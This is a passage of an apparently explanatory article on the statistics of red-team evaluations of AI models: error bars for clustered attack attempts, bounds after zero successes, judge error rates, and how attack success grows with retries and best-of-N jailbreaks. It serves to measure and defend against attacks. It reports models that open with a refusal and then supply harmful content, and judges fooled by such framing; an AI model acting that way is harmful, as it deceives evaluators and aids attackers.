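The average a/(a + b) must equal 29/1,100, and the probability of ten failures must equal 100/110, the share of scenarios with no success. These two conditions give a ≈ 0.041 and b ≈ 1.50, so r ≈ 0.39. The design effect is about 4.5, so the 1,100 attempts provide about as much information as 240 independent ones. The standard error of the attack success rate over attempts rises from 0.48 to 1.03 percentage points, and the approximate 95% interval widens from 1.7–3.6% to 0.6–4.7%.

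This estimate of r assumes a beta-binomial distribution, because Anthropic does not publish how the 29 successes were divided among the 10 scenarios. Without that assumption, r could range from 0.19 to 0.69. It would be 0.19 if nine scenarios had three successes each and one had two, giving an effective sample size of about 400. It would be 0.69 if two scenarios had ten successes each, one had two and seven had one each, giving an effective sample size of about 150. The effective sample size is far below 1,100 for every possible split.

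Fable 5.1's filters for cybersecurity and biology passed some sessions to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5, and 21 of the 29 successes came through these fallback models, 20 of them through Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts, or about 120, and roughly one in six of those succeeded. Fable 5.1 handled roughly 920 attempts itself, of which 8 succeeded, or just under 1%. The older model may not explain the whole gap, because the scenarios that trigger the cybersecurity filter may also differ from the others in ways that affect success. But if the filter reacts to a scenario's content, it will tend to send several of that scenario's ten attempts to the same weaker model, which would cause successes to cluster within scenarios. The 2.64% success rate therefore describes Fable 5.1 together with its routing rules, and changing those rules could change the rate even if the model stayed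 the same.

### When no attempt succeeds

Anthropic repeated the test with auto mode, which combines checks on incoming content with a filter that blocks dangerous actions. None of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. The zero-success formula gives 95% upper bounds of 0.27% for 1,100 independent attempts and 2.7% for 110, which are both correct but measure different things.

The 0.27% bound applies to the average success rate over attempts on these 110 scenarios. It holds even if some scenarios are much more vulnerable than others, because for a given average rate, unequal rates make zero successes less likely. It requires only that repeated runs of one scenario be independent. A developer can use this bound to judge whether the listed attacks still work against this version of the product.

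The 2.7% bound applies to new scenarios of the same kind. Each scenario counts as one observation, which records whether any of its ten attempts succeeded. Since none did in the 110 scenarios, 2.7% is an upper bound on the ASR@10, the share of such scenarios in which an attacker with ten attempts would succeed. It is also an upper bound on the success rate of single attempts on new scenarios, since one attempt cannot succeed more often than ten. The bound requires the 110 scenarios to be a random sample from the wider group. Anthropic chose environments in which the model always encounters the attack, and took the attacks from tests on one earlier model, so the wider group is at best injections like these and does not include everything a browser agent may encounter.

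Someone who knew r could calculate a bound between these two for new scenarios, but a clean record provides no estimate of r. The correlation r is the variance between scenarios divided by the total variance, and both variances are zero when every attempt fails. The data therefore fit perfect correlation as well as they fit complete independence. If auto mode left r at the 0.39 estimated without safeguards, the beta-binomial bound on the success rate of single attempts would be about 0.76%. But there is little reason to expect r to stay the same. Safeguards might stop the occasional successes and leave one or two scenarios where attacks still succeed almost every time, which would raise r.

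A Bayesian analysis uses a prior on r in place of the missing estimate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* proposes a beta-binomial model whose default prior has a median r of about 0.6. For 110 scenarios with ten failed attempts each, this model gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on the success rate for new scenarios. Other assumptions about r give bounds from 0.27% to 2.7%. These assumptions cannot be checked from the test results, and only the 2.7% bound holds for every r.

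### Correcting the error bars

When some attempts do succeed, the cheapest remedy is a clustered standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for tests whose questions come in related groups. The formula can be written as

SE² = (1/N²) × Σ over scenarios [ Σ over attempts in the scenario (s − s̄) ]²

where s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and s̄ is the overall success rate. Adding the deviations within each scenario before squaring them lets attempts that end the same way reinforce each other. If every scenario has the same number of attempts, the tester can get nearly the same answer by averaging each scenario's results and applying the ordinary standard error to those averages. For the browser test, the formula gives between 0.80 and 1.30 percentage points, depending on how the 29 successes were divided.

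Miller calculated clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three ordinary benchmarks. The clustered error was three times as large as the unclustered one on DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It was 1.9 times as large on a mathematics benchmark of 250 questions, each asked in ten languages, and 10% larger on RACE-H, a reading test with only about three questions per passage.

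Miller also warns against pooling repeated answers to the same question as if they were independent. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error that does this by dividing by the total number of runs, although elsewhere in the paper they treat the tasks as a sample from a larger population. Their formula is safe for claims about the listed tasks because it tends to overstate the error there, but it understates the error for claims about new tasks.

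Clustered errors take almost no extra computing, and the Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates them from tables of individual results. But they need enough scenarios to be reliable. In simulations with at most 100 data points, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found that clustered intervals contained the true rate too rarely. For the browser test, almost all the information about r comes from 10 scenarios, so even the widened interval of 0.6–4.7% is rough. If no attempt succeeds, the clustered and ordinary errors are both zero.

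Another remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole scenarios. The tester draws 110 scenarios at random from the 110 tested, allowing repeats, keeps all ten attempts from each, and recalculates the success rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) applies a similar procedure to 15,960 runs of attacked agents. The agent took an unsafe action in 9,199 of them, and in 84.9% of those the attack had arrived through an online service's response instead of a local file. Treating the 9,199 runs as independent would give an interval extending less than one percentage point on each side of that figure. Resampling whole tasks gave an interval of 80.1% to 89.4%, more than six times as wide. Even this wider interval does not account for the similarity between tasks that share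 a scenario. When no attempt succeeds, resampling whole scenarios gives an interval of zero width, as the ordinary bootstrap does.

A hierarchical model, such as the beta-binomial, estimates the average rate and the variation between scenarios together. More levels can represent attempts within scenarios, scenarios within attack types, and so on. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, provides a general framework of this kind. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, only a hierarchical Bayesian model had the right coverage at every sample size.

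Zhang and Martinez found a similar advantage on real data. They used two models to estimate how often an AI judge accepts a wrong answer, and compared the results with human labels. The model that assumed independent ratings produced 95% intervals that missed the human-based value in all 42 settings. On their main question set, the intervals from a beta-binomial version contained this value, and the true share of correct answers, 90% of the time. However, a beta-binomial model assumes that vulnerability follows a Beta distribution across scenarios. This distribution may fit badly if most scenarios are safe and a few belong to a separate, highly vulnerable type, and testers who see few successes can't detect the poor fit from their data.

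### More scenarios or more attempts?

These corrections give an honest error bar, but they don't make the test more informative. Adding scenarios does. Mustahsan and colleagues write the variance of the average for n scenarios with m attempts each as

variance = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm)

where σ_b² is the variance between scenarios and σ_w² the average variance within them. With a fixed total of nm attempts, the second term does not change, so the first favors as many scenarios as possible. The table divides 1,100 attempts in five ways, using the browser test's average rate of 2.64% and r = 0.39. The last column gives the bound for new scenarios that would hold for every r if no attempt succeeded.

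| Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Effective sample size | Standard error (percentage points) | 95% upper bound after no successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 1 | 1,100 | 0.48 | 0.27% |
| 550 | 2 | 790 | 0.57 | 0.54% |
| 220 | 5 | 428 | 0.77 | 1.4% |
| 110 | 10 | 242 | 1.03 | 2.7% |
| 22 | 50 | 54 | 2.2 | 12.7% |

The table treats a new scenario as free, but a realistic one may need a working website, a believable task and an attack suited to both. If building a scenario costs as much as c attempts, the variance for a given total cost is lowest at

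m = √( c × (1 − r)/r )

With c = 20 and r = 0.39, the best number of attempts per scenario is between five and six. The browser test's 110 scenarios with ten attempts each would then cost as much as 3,300 attempts. The same money would pay for 132 scenarios with five attempts each, which would raise the effective sample size only from 242 to 257. It would also pay for 157 scenarios with one attempt each, but that would lower the effective sample size to 157. Ten attempts per scenario is therefore reasonable if scenarios are expensive, but wasteful if a program can generate them cheaply.

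*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also favors variety over repetition, based on an experiment with the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the paper recommends using the budget for new questions first, then for new wordings of the prompt once the questions run out. For attack tests, the equivalent would be to add scenarios, then attack templates, and only then repeated runs.

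Testers still need to repeat some scenarios, because they cannot estimate r from one attempt per scenario, and measuring ASR@10 directly takes ten attempts per scenario. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that the repeats need not cover every scenario. Its example has 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, but the tester can make only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. If all five runs of each task would give the same result, one run per task yields the exact score. But a tester who runs each task only once cannot tell whether repeated runs would agree, so the interval has to stay wide.

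Cheng and colleagues therefore use 880 runs to cover every task once and the other 220 to repeat randomly chosen tasks. When the paired runs rarely disagree, the interval can be narrower. On a coding benchmark, this design gave narrower intervals than choosing the same number of runs at random for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%. The intervals are for the score on the planned runs of the listed tasks, so they don't include the extra uncertainty about new tasks. A security tester could still use this design by running every scenario once and repeating a random quarter of them to check whether the outcomes agree.

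### Differences between benchmarks

A benchmark is itself a cluster, because its scenarios share designers, an attacker, software and a definition of success. The attack success rate for a model may therefore differ greatly from one benchmark to another. Anthropic reports results for Fable 5.1 on several benchmarks, all without the safeguards designed against prompt injection. Attacks succeeded in 0.07% of attempts in 14 computer-use scenarios, 2.64% in the browser test and 9.26% in 40 coding scenarios. A stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts in the same coding scenarios.

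More attempts would not have narrowed that range. Each coding test allowed 200 attempts per scenario, or 8,000 in total. If all of them were independent, the margin of error around 56.87% would be about one percentage point, but changing the attacker moved the rate by 48 points. It also changed the ranking of models. Claude Opus 5's rate was 2.68% against the first attacker, much lower than Fable 5.1's, and 90.93% against the second, much higher than Fable 5.1's. Fallbacks complicate the comparison, because Opus 4.8 answered most of Fable 5.1's requests in both coding tests and accounted for all the successful attacks.

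Differences between benchmarks add a third term to the variance formula, σ_B²/K, where K is the number of benchmarks. With one benchmark, this term stays at σ_B² however many scenarios and attempts the tester adds. The tester also cannot estimate σ_B² from one benchmark, because estimating a variance requires at least two values. Running several benchmarks gives only a rough idea of the spread, because developers choose benchmarks for convenience and relevance, and nobody has a list of all possible attack settings to sample from at random.

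## How often is the judge wrong, and how much does it matter?

The bounds and error bars described so far assume that every verdict is correct. In large tests the judge is usually a trained classifier or a language model, and either kind can err in both directions. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge records as successes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that it records as successes. If α is the true success rate, then

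expected measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

When attacks rarely succeed, false positives can make up most of the measured success rate. Suppose an attack succeeds on 0.1% of attempts, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. In 10,000 attempts there are about 10 real successes, of which the judge flags 9, and 9,990 failures, of which it flags about 100. The measured rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and about eleven of every twelve recorded successes are false. The judge still labels 99% of the attempts correctly, so high overall accuracy does not ensure that the measured rate is close to the true rate.

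False positives also build up over repeated attempts. If an attacker makes 100 failed attempts on each scenario and this judge's errors are independent, it will record at least one success in 63% of scenarios. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found signs of this on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. A best-of-N attack had the highest ASR of the attacks compared based on the judge's scores, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged answers that people had rated harmful. That correction is rough, because a scenario is more likely to contain a real success if it has several flagged answers than if it has one.

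### When the judge misses successes

If a judge misses some successful attacks, a record of zero successes is weaker evidence that the true success rate, α, is low. The zero-success formula gives an upper bound on the rate at which the judge flags attempts. That rate is at least TPR × α, where TPR is the share of successful attacks the judge flags, so dividing the formula's result by the TPR gives an upper bound on α. After 299 attempts with no recorded success, the 95% upper bound on α is 1.0% for a perfect judge, 1.1% for a TPR of 90% and 5% for a TPR of 20%.

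The TPR is also an estimate. If a judge recognized 45 of 50 known successes, its TPR could plausibly be as low as 78%. Splitting the permitted 5% error equally between the TPR and the attempts accounts for this uncertainty, and raises the bound after 299 attempts to 1.6%.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a zero count that meant almost nothing. An automatic quality check for an AI agent that takes food and drink orders flagged none of 100 conversations in which human review confirmed 23 defects. The judge model often detected such problems, and in a set of 220 conversations it noted suspected bugs in 125. But the check did not use these notes, only crashes and a few fixed rules, so its TPR for most of the defects was effectively zero, and dividing by zero gives no bound. Security tests can have the same gap. A program that checks whether an agent emailed a secret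 file will record nothing if the agent posts the file on a website instead.

### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the first formula for α gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example above, this is (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.1%, the true rate. But the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either one can change the result a lot. If the tester had estimated the FPR at 0.9%, the corrected rate would be 0.21%, and at 1.1% it would be negative. To estimate the FPR to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 38,000 failed attempts.

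Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate. With m for the measured ASR over n attempts, and n₀ and n₁ for the numbers of human-labeled failures and successes used to estimate the error rates, it is

variance = [ m(1 − m)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

At low success rates, α² is tiny and (1 − α)² is close to 1, so uncertainty about the FPR matters far more than uncertainty about the TPR. With 10,000 attempts, 1,000 labeled failures and 100 labeled successes, the standard error in the example is 0.37 percentage points, almost four times the success rate. Poor judges also make the denominator small. As the TPR approaches the FPR, verdicts carry less information and the variance grows without limit.

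A tester who only needs to show that the rate is below some limit has an easier task. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the first formula to convert the limit on the true rate into a limit on the measured rate, then lower that limit to allow for uncertainty in the error rates and the sample. With the numbers above, a tester can claim a true rate below 1% if the measured rate is below about 1.3%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass more often than not. To claim a true rate below 0.2%, the tester would need a measured rate below about 0.6%. That is less than the judge's FPR, so even a model that never gave a harmful answer would usually fail.

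### One judge, different errors

These corrections assume that the judge's error rates are the same in the test as in the labeled sample, but the rates may differ from model to model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe systems, each with a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. On one system, the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, which gives a measured rate of 46%. On the other, it has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, which gives a measured rate of 60%. More attempts would make this false difference look more certain.

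The example is hypothetical, but real judges also make more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak experiment in which two judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful behavior but rarely made this error on other models. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared labels from Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard, with human labels for five models. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.83 on answers from Llama 3.1-8B and only 0.12 on answers from Qwen3-8B.

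Estimating the error rates once and applying them to every model can therefore make a comparison worse. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied judges that mark exam answers right or wrong. On biology questions, one judge's gap between TPR and FPR was 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. A correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler recommends labeling some answers from each model and reporting the gap for each.

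### Comparisons with human labels

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority verdicts of three human annotators on 596 answers from many models and attacks. About 270 of the answers were harmful. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, a model trained for this task, and the other three were small chat models with a short grading prompt. The error rates in the table follow from Gao's reported precision and recall. The last column applies them to a test in which 1% of attempts succeed.

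| Judge | TPR | FPR | Measured ASR on Gao's set (true rate 45%) | Expected measured ASR at a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% | 17% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 0.9% | 8% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 0.6% | 3% | 0.7% |

The two Qwen judges come closest to the true rate in the last column, but only because their false positives happen to offset the successes they miss. Larger chat models or better prompts would probably do better, but Gao tested neither.

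Gao suggests multiplying the measured ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. The HarmBench classifier's precision is 83.5%, and on Gao's set the correction gives 44%, close to the true 45%. But precision falls as successes become rarer. At a true rate of 1%, the same correction would only lower the measured ASR from 17% to 14%. The Rogan-Gladen formula avoids this error because the TPR and FPR do not depend directly on how common successes are.

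Superficial features of an answer can also mislead a judge. When Gao added a refusal sentence to the start of otherwise unchanged harmful answers, chat models used as judges reversed 39% to 88% of their correct verdicts, while the HarmBench classifier reversed only 0.4%. A defense that only makes a model apologize before complying could look effective if a chat model is the judge.

Schwinn and colleagues collected human labels for 6,642 answers to attacks, all of which one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time on average. This doesn't measure their accuracy over all attempts, because most failed attacks end in plain refusals, which are easy to label and which the first judge had already screened out. Still, a second automatic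 judge may be little help with the answers that the first one mislabeled.

Human labels also depend on what people count as a success. Schwinn and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counted an answer only if it was usable, relevant to the attacker's goal and, for technical requests, specific enough for an expert to check. A judge's measured accuracy may therefore differ greatly between the two standards.

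*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this ambiguity by listing what a harmful answer to each of its 200 questions must contain. Jailbreak methods previously credited with success rates above 90% scored about 30% at most, and scores varied at least 76% less between judge models. The new questions and partial-credit scoring also contributed to the drop in success rates, so the drop does not measure how often earlier judges were wrong.

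### Ten verdicts in a row

A judge that samples its verdicts can also give different verdicts on the same input. Monteuuis and colleagues tested four jailbreak methods on five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two sizes of Llama Guard 3 as judges. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge returned k harmful verdicts in a row. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the attack success rate over prompts by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. For PAIR, an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. With the judge's temperature at 0, the rate was the same for every k, so the drops came from randomness in the judge.

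The size of the effect is less certain. Monteuuis and colleagues mention a set of 10 prompts, where one changed outcome moves the rate by 10 points, but they calculate confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts. With five runs per prompt, a measured rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 1 point for 1,000 prompts and 11 points for 10. Clustering of results within prompts would widen both margins.

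Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict overstates attack success and that an answer judged harmful every time really is harmful, but their experiment cannot show either because it includes no human labels. A judge at temperature 0 that mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one will make the same mistake ten times. Requiring unanimous verdicts also lowers the count of successes whether or not the original count was too high. If a judge flags a harmful answer 90% of the time, requiring ten flags in a row cuts its TPR on such answers to 35%. A majority vote would remove most of the randomness and still catch nearly all of these answers.

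They also propose running the jailbreak prompt itself k times and accepting it only if every answer is harmful. This is a sensible measure of reliability for an attacker who has one chance, but many attackers can try again and need only one success. A prompt that works half the time would succeed ten times in a row with probability 0.1%, and at least once in ten attempts with probability 99.9%.

### Panels of judges

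Several different judges can catch errors that one judge would repeat. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used a panel of judge models to check automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, covering 7,826 harmful requests. A fast automatic scorer flagged apparent successes, which the panel then reviewed. An earlier version of the study used three judges, but one of them confirmed 99% to 100% of the flagged answers and so added almost nothing. The current version uses five judges from different companies and counts a success only if at least four agree. This panel confirmed 47% of the 6,840 flagged answers.

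The judges varied widely in strictness. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20% of the flagged answers, while the other four confirmed 58% to 67%. The number of votes required therefore has a large effect on the results. The table gives the attack success rate over attempts for the two types of attack that Franco ran in full against all three models:

| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
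|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| 4 of 5 | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| 5 of 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, but whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 is the most vulnerable depends on the rule. Franco argues that using the same panel for every model shifts all the rates in the same direction and leaves the comparison between models intact. But Chouldechova and colleagues' example shows that if the judges are more likely to misread one model's style, the panel will favor the others. Agreement among judges does not rule this out, since Schwinn and colleagues found that their judges agreed almost unanimously on some types of request and were still often wrong.

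The panel also reviews only the answers the scorer flagged, so it can't catch successes the scorer missed. Franco used a different scorer for one of the two attacks on Fable 5.1, and the panel confirmed 94% of the answers it flagged, compared with 54% and 60% for the same attack on the other two models. The new scorer may have been more accurate, or it may have flagged only the most obvious successes and missed more of the others. Because the scorer can miss successes, Franco treats the reported rates as lower bounds. But without a large human audit, the rates could still be too high if the panel confirmed false positives.

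### Which answers should people read?

To show that an attack works, or that a model is at least this vulnerable, it is enough to have people review every recorded success. This removes false positives, and any successes the judge missed could only strengthen the conclusion. Reviewers need to read whole answers. Franco read a sample of answers that all five judges had confirmed. About a fifth opened with a refusal or a defensive or educational framing, and most of these then supplied what the attacker wanted.

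Showing that an attack rarely or never works also requires checking a random sample of the recorded failures. In the example with 10,000 attempts, reviewers who read all 109 flagged answers would find 9 real successes. If they also read a random 300 of the other 9,891 answers and found nothing harmful, the judge could still have missed up to 97 successes, at 95% confidence. That would bring the total to as many as 106, or 1.1% of attempts. Reading a random 3,000 unflagged answers without finding a success would lower the maximum total to 17, or 0.17%. These limits apply to the attempts already made, and a claim about future attempts needs a further margin for chance.

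Testers can skip the failures only if they have good evidence that the judge misses almost nothing. A program that checks for one precisely defined outcome may meet this standard for that outcome.

Sampling uncertain verdicts more heavily makes better use of reviewers' time. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a human annotator labeled 250 answers, drawn more heavily from those with judge scores near the threshold for success. The researchers then weighted each score range by its share of all answers. Replacing the judge's labels with human ones changed the attack success rate (ASR) by between −3.4 and +7.2 percentage points in the four test conditions, but did not reverse the main comparisons. The sample should still include some answers that the judge scored as clear failures, because confident verdicts can also be wrong.

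Random samples from strong models contain few successes, so they give a poor estimate of the judge's TPR. The *AI Security Leaderboard* reports 89% agreement between its automatic judges and human labels on 600 answers. It drew 100 answers at random from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which rarely gave harmful answers. If only two of a model's 100 answers were successes, the TPR estimate for that model would depend on two verdicts. Adding harmful answers from weaker models would provide more successes, but the judge's TPR may differ on those answers.

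New attacks can also make an old validation set incomplete. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) used 859 human-labeled answers to develop and calibrate its judge, but none came from two attacks that the benchmark added later. Nine reviewers labeled the same 40 answers to check their agreement, and one person labeled the rest.

A single reviewer also misses defects. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 of the ordering agent's conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common, so together they flagged 16. If the reviewers miss defects independently and raise no false alarms, the estimated total is 15 × 9/8, or about 17 conversations, which suggests that both missed about one. If they tend to overlook the same subtle defects, the true number is higher.

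## What happens when the attacker can try many times?

A model that resists 95% of attacks may still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. The security firm Gray Swan measured this for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time (ASR@1). Attackers succeeded at least once in 33.6% of cases with ten attempts (ASR@10) and in 63% with 100 attempts (ASR@100). For some rival models, success rates reached 92%.

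### From one attempt to many

Because k independent attempts with success probability p all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance of at least one success on a scenario is

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 0.1%, this is 1% for ten attempts, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. For a test with S scenarios, each with its own success probability pᵢ, the tester averages the results:

ASR@k = 1 − (1/S) × Σ (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

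If every scenario in the Opus 4.5 test had the same 4.7% success rate, the ASR would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured figures are lower because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Attacks on the easy scenarios succeed within the first few attempts, and further attempts on them add nothing to the ASR. After 100 attempts, most of the scenarios where no attack has succeeded have success rates well below 1%, so any further growth in the ASR depends on the hardest scenarios. For any given average success rate, differences between scenarios lower the ASR@k, so assuming the same rate for every scenario gives an upper limit.

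Suppose each attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time in 63% of the scenarios and never in the rest. The ASR would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34.1% for ten and 63.0% for 100, which matches the Opus 4.5 figures. But the other 37% of the scenarios may not be immune. If attempts there succeeded 0.01% of the time instead of never, the ASR@100 would rise by less than half a percentage point, yet with 10,000 attempts, at least one would succeed in most of those scenarios.

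The 4.7% figure also comes from testing with unusually good attacks. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, Gray Swan took them from a public competition and chose ones that had worked against several models.

A defense can look excellent on single attempts and still do poorly against retries. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two defenses for Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, on 100 harmful requests with 100 attempts at each. The first defense, which has the model assess each request before answering, stopped 99.8% of attempts. The second, a separate classifier that screens requests, stopped 95.6%. Yet with 100 attempts per request, attackers got past the first defense on 12 requests and the second on 10. The roughly 20 attempts that got past the self-assessment were scattered over those 12 requests, while the roughly 440 that got past the classifier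 were all on the same 10. The difference between 12 and 10 could easily be chance, but the single-attempt figures make the first defense look about 20 times better.

Anthropic's results for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, show something similar. In computer-use tests with extended thinking, added safeguards cut the success rate of a single attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%. When the attacker had 200 attempts and could refine the attack along the way, the success rate was 85.7% without the safeguards and 92.9% with them. Those percentages match 12 and 13 out of 14 scenarios, so the increase may be due to chance, but the safeguards showed no benefit against a persistent attacker in this test.

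### Estimating ASR@k from recorded attempts

A tester who has recorded n attempts on a scenario, c of them successful, could put the observed rate c/n into the formula for ASR@k, but the result would be too low on average. Suppose the true success rate is 10%, so the true ASR@5 is 41.0%. If many testers each made ten attempts and used their observed rates, their estimates would average 34.9%. The formula's curve flattens as the success rate rises, so an observed rate that is too low reduces the estimate by more than one that is too high by the same amount increases it.

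*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an estimator without this bias, for models that get several tries at a programming problem. It asks how likely a random selection of k of the n recorded attempts is to contain at least one success:

estimated ASR@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If fewer than k attempts failed, every selection contains a success and the estimate is 1. With one success in ten attempts, the estimated ASR@5 is 50%, because a random five of the ten include the successful attempt half the time. The tester calculates this for every scenario and averages the results. The tester can also use the same records to estimate how many attempts an attacker would need. If the attempts came in random order, the first success would arrive on average at attempt (n + 1)/(c + 1), which is about the 20th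 for four successes in 100.

The estimator needs at least k recorded attempts, and they must be real retries. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their attacks had sent an identical prompt 100 times to a model at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. Each answer looked normal on its own, but the 100 answers differed only through numerical noise, so they amounted to one attempt copied 100 times. To catch this, they now divide the number of distinct answers by the number of attempts. After they raised the temperature to 1.0, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main tests. A low ratio isn't always a fault, since a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same standard refusal each time.

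### Best-of-N attacks and the power law

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-of-N attack, which sends a harmful request many times with small random changes to its lettering. The study used 159 requests, and people reviewed every answer that the automatic judge flagged. With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded for 89% of requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of that year. A single unaltered request worked 0.6% of the time on Sonnet. With 100 attempts, the attack succeeded for 41% of requests on Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o, and the whole GPT-4o run cost $9.

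The random changes contributed much more than resampling alone. After 500 attempts on GPT-4o, the ASR was 56% with the changes, 22 times the rate from sending the unaltered request 500 times. But few of the successful prompts were reliable. When Hughes and colleagues sent them again at temperature 1, they worked only about 30% of the time. Blocking the prompts that an attacker found would achieve little, because the attacker can find others in the same way. Some requests were consistently harder than others, and the order of difficulty was similar across models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

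On most models, the ASR rose with the number of attempts N along a regular curve:

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

When the ASR is close to 1, the left side is nearly equal to 1 − ASR@N, the share of requests on which the attack has not yet succeeded. The right side is a power law, so multiplying N by ten always divides it by the same factor. The two figures for Sonnet give b ≈ 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the left side. Hughes and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 1,000 attempts on each text request and predicted the ASR at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that proved most vulnerable.

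The power law is surprising because the chance that all k attempts at one request fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and this falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the data of Hughes and colleagues and found that each request did follow the exponential. The power law appears only in the average over requests. After k attempts, the attacker has succeeded on nearly all requests with p well above 1/k and almost none with p well below it, so the share of requests not yet broken is close to the share with p below 1/k.

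For example, if every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally common, the average of (1 − p)ᵏ is 1/(k + 1), or 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100. This is a power law with b = 1, although each request's chance of survival falls exponentially. In general, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). For b = 0.28, the share of requests with p below 0.01% is about half the share with p below 0.1%. Llama 3 8B did not follow the power law because the attack broke every request within the available attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average's decline.

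### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

If the spread of p determines the curve, a tester can estimate that spread from a small test and calculate the rest. SABER, a method from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assumes that p follows a Beta(α, β) distribution across requests, as in the beta-binomial model for clustered attempts. Averaging (1 − p)ᴺ over this distribution gives, for large N,

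1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The share of surviving requests falls as a power law with exponent α, and a larger α means a faster fall. (One passage in the paper has this backwards.) The tester makes n attempts on each request, counts the successes and finds the α and β that make those counts most probable. The most accurate version of SABER then starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only α to extend it:

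1 − ASR@N = (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

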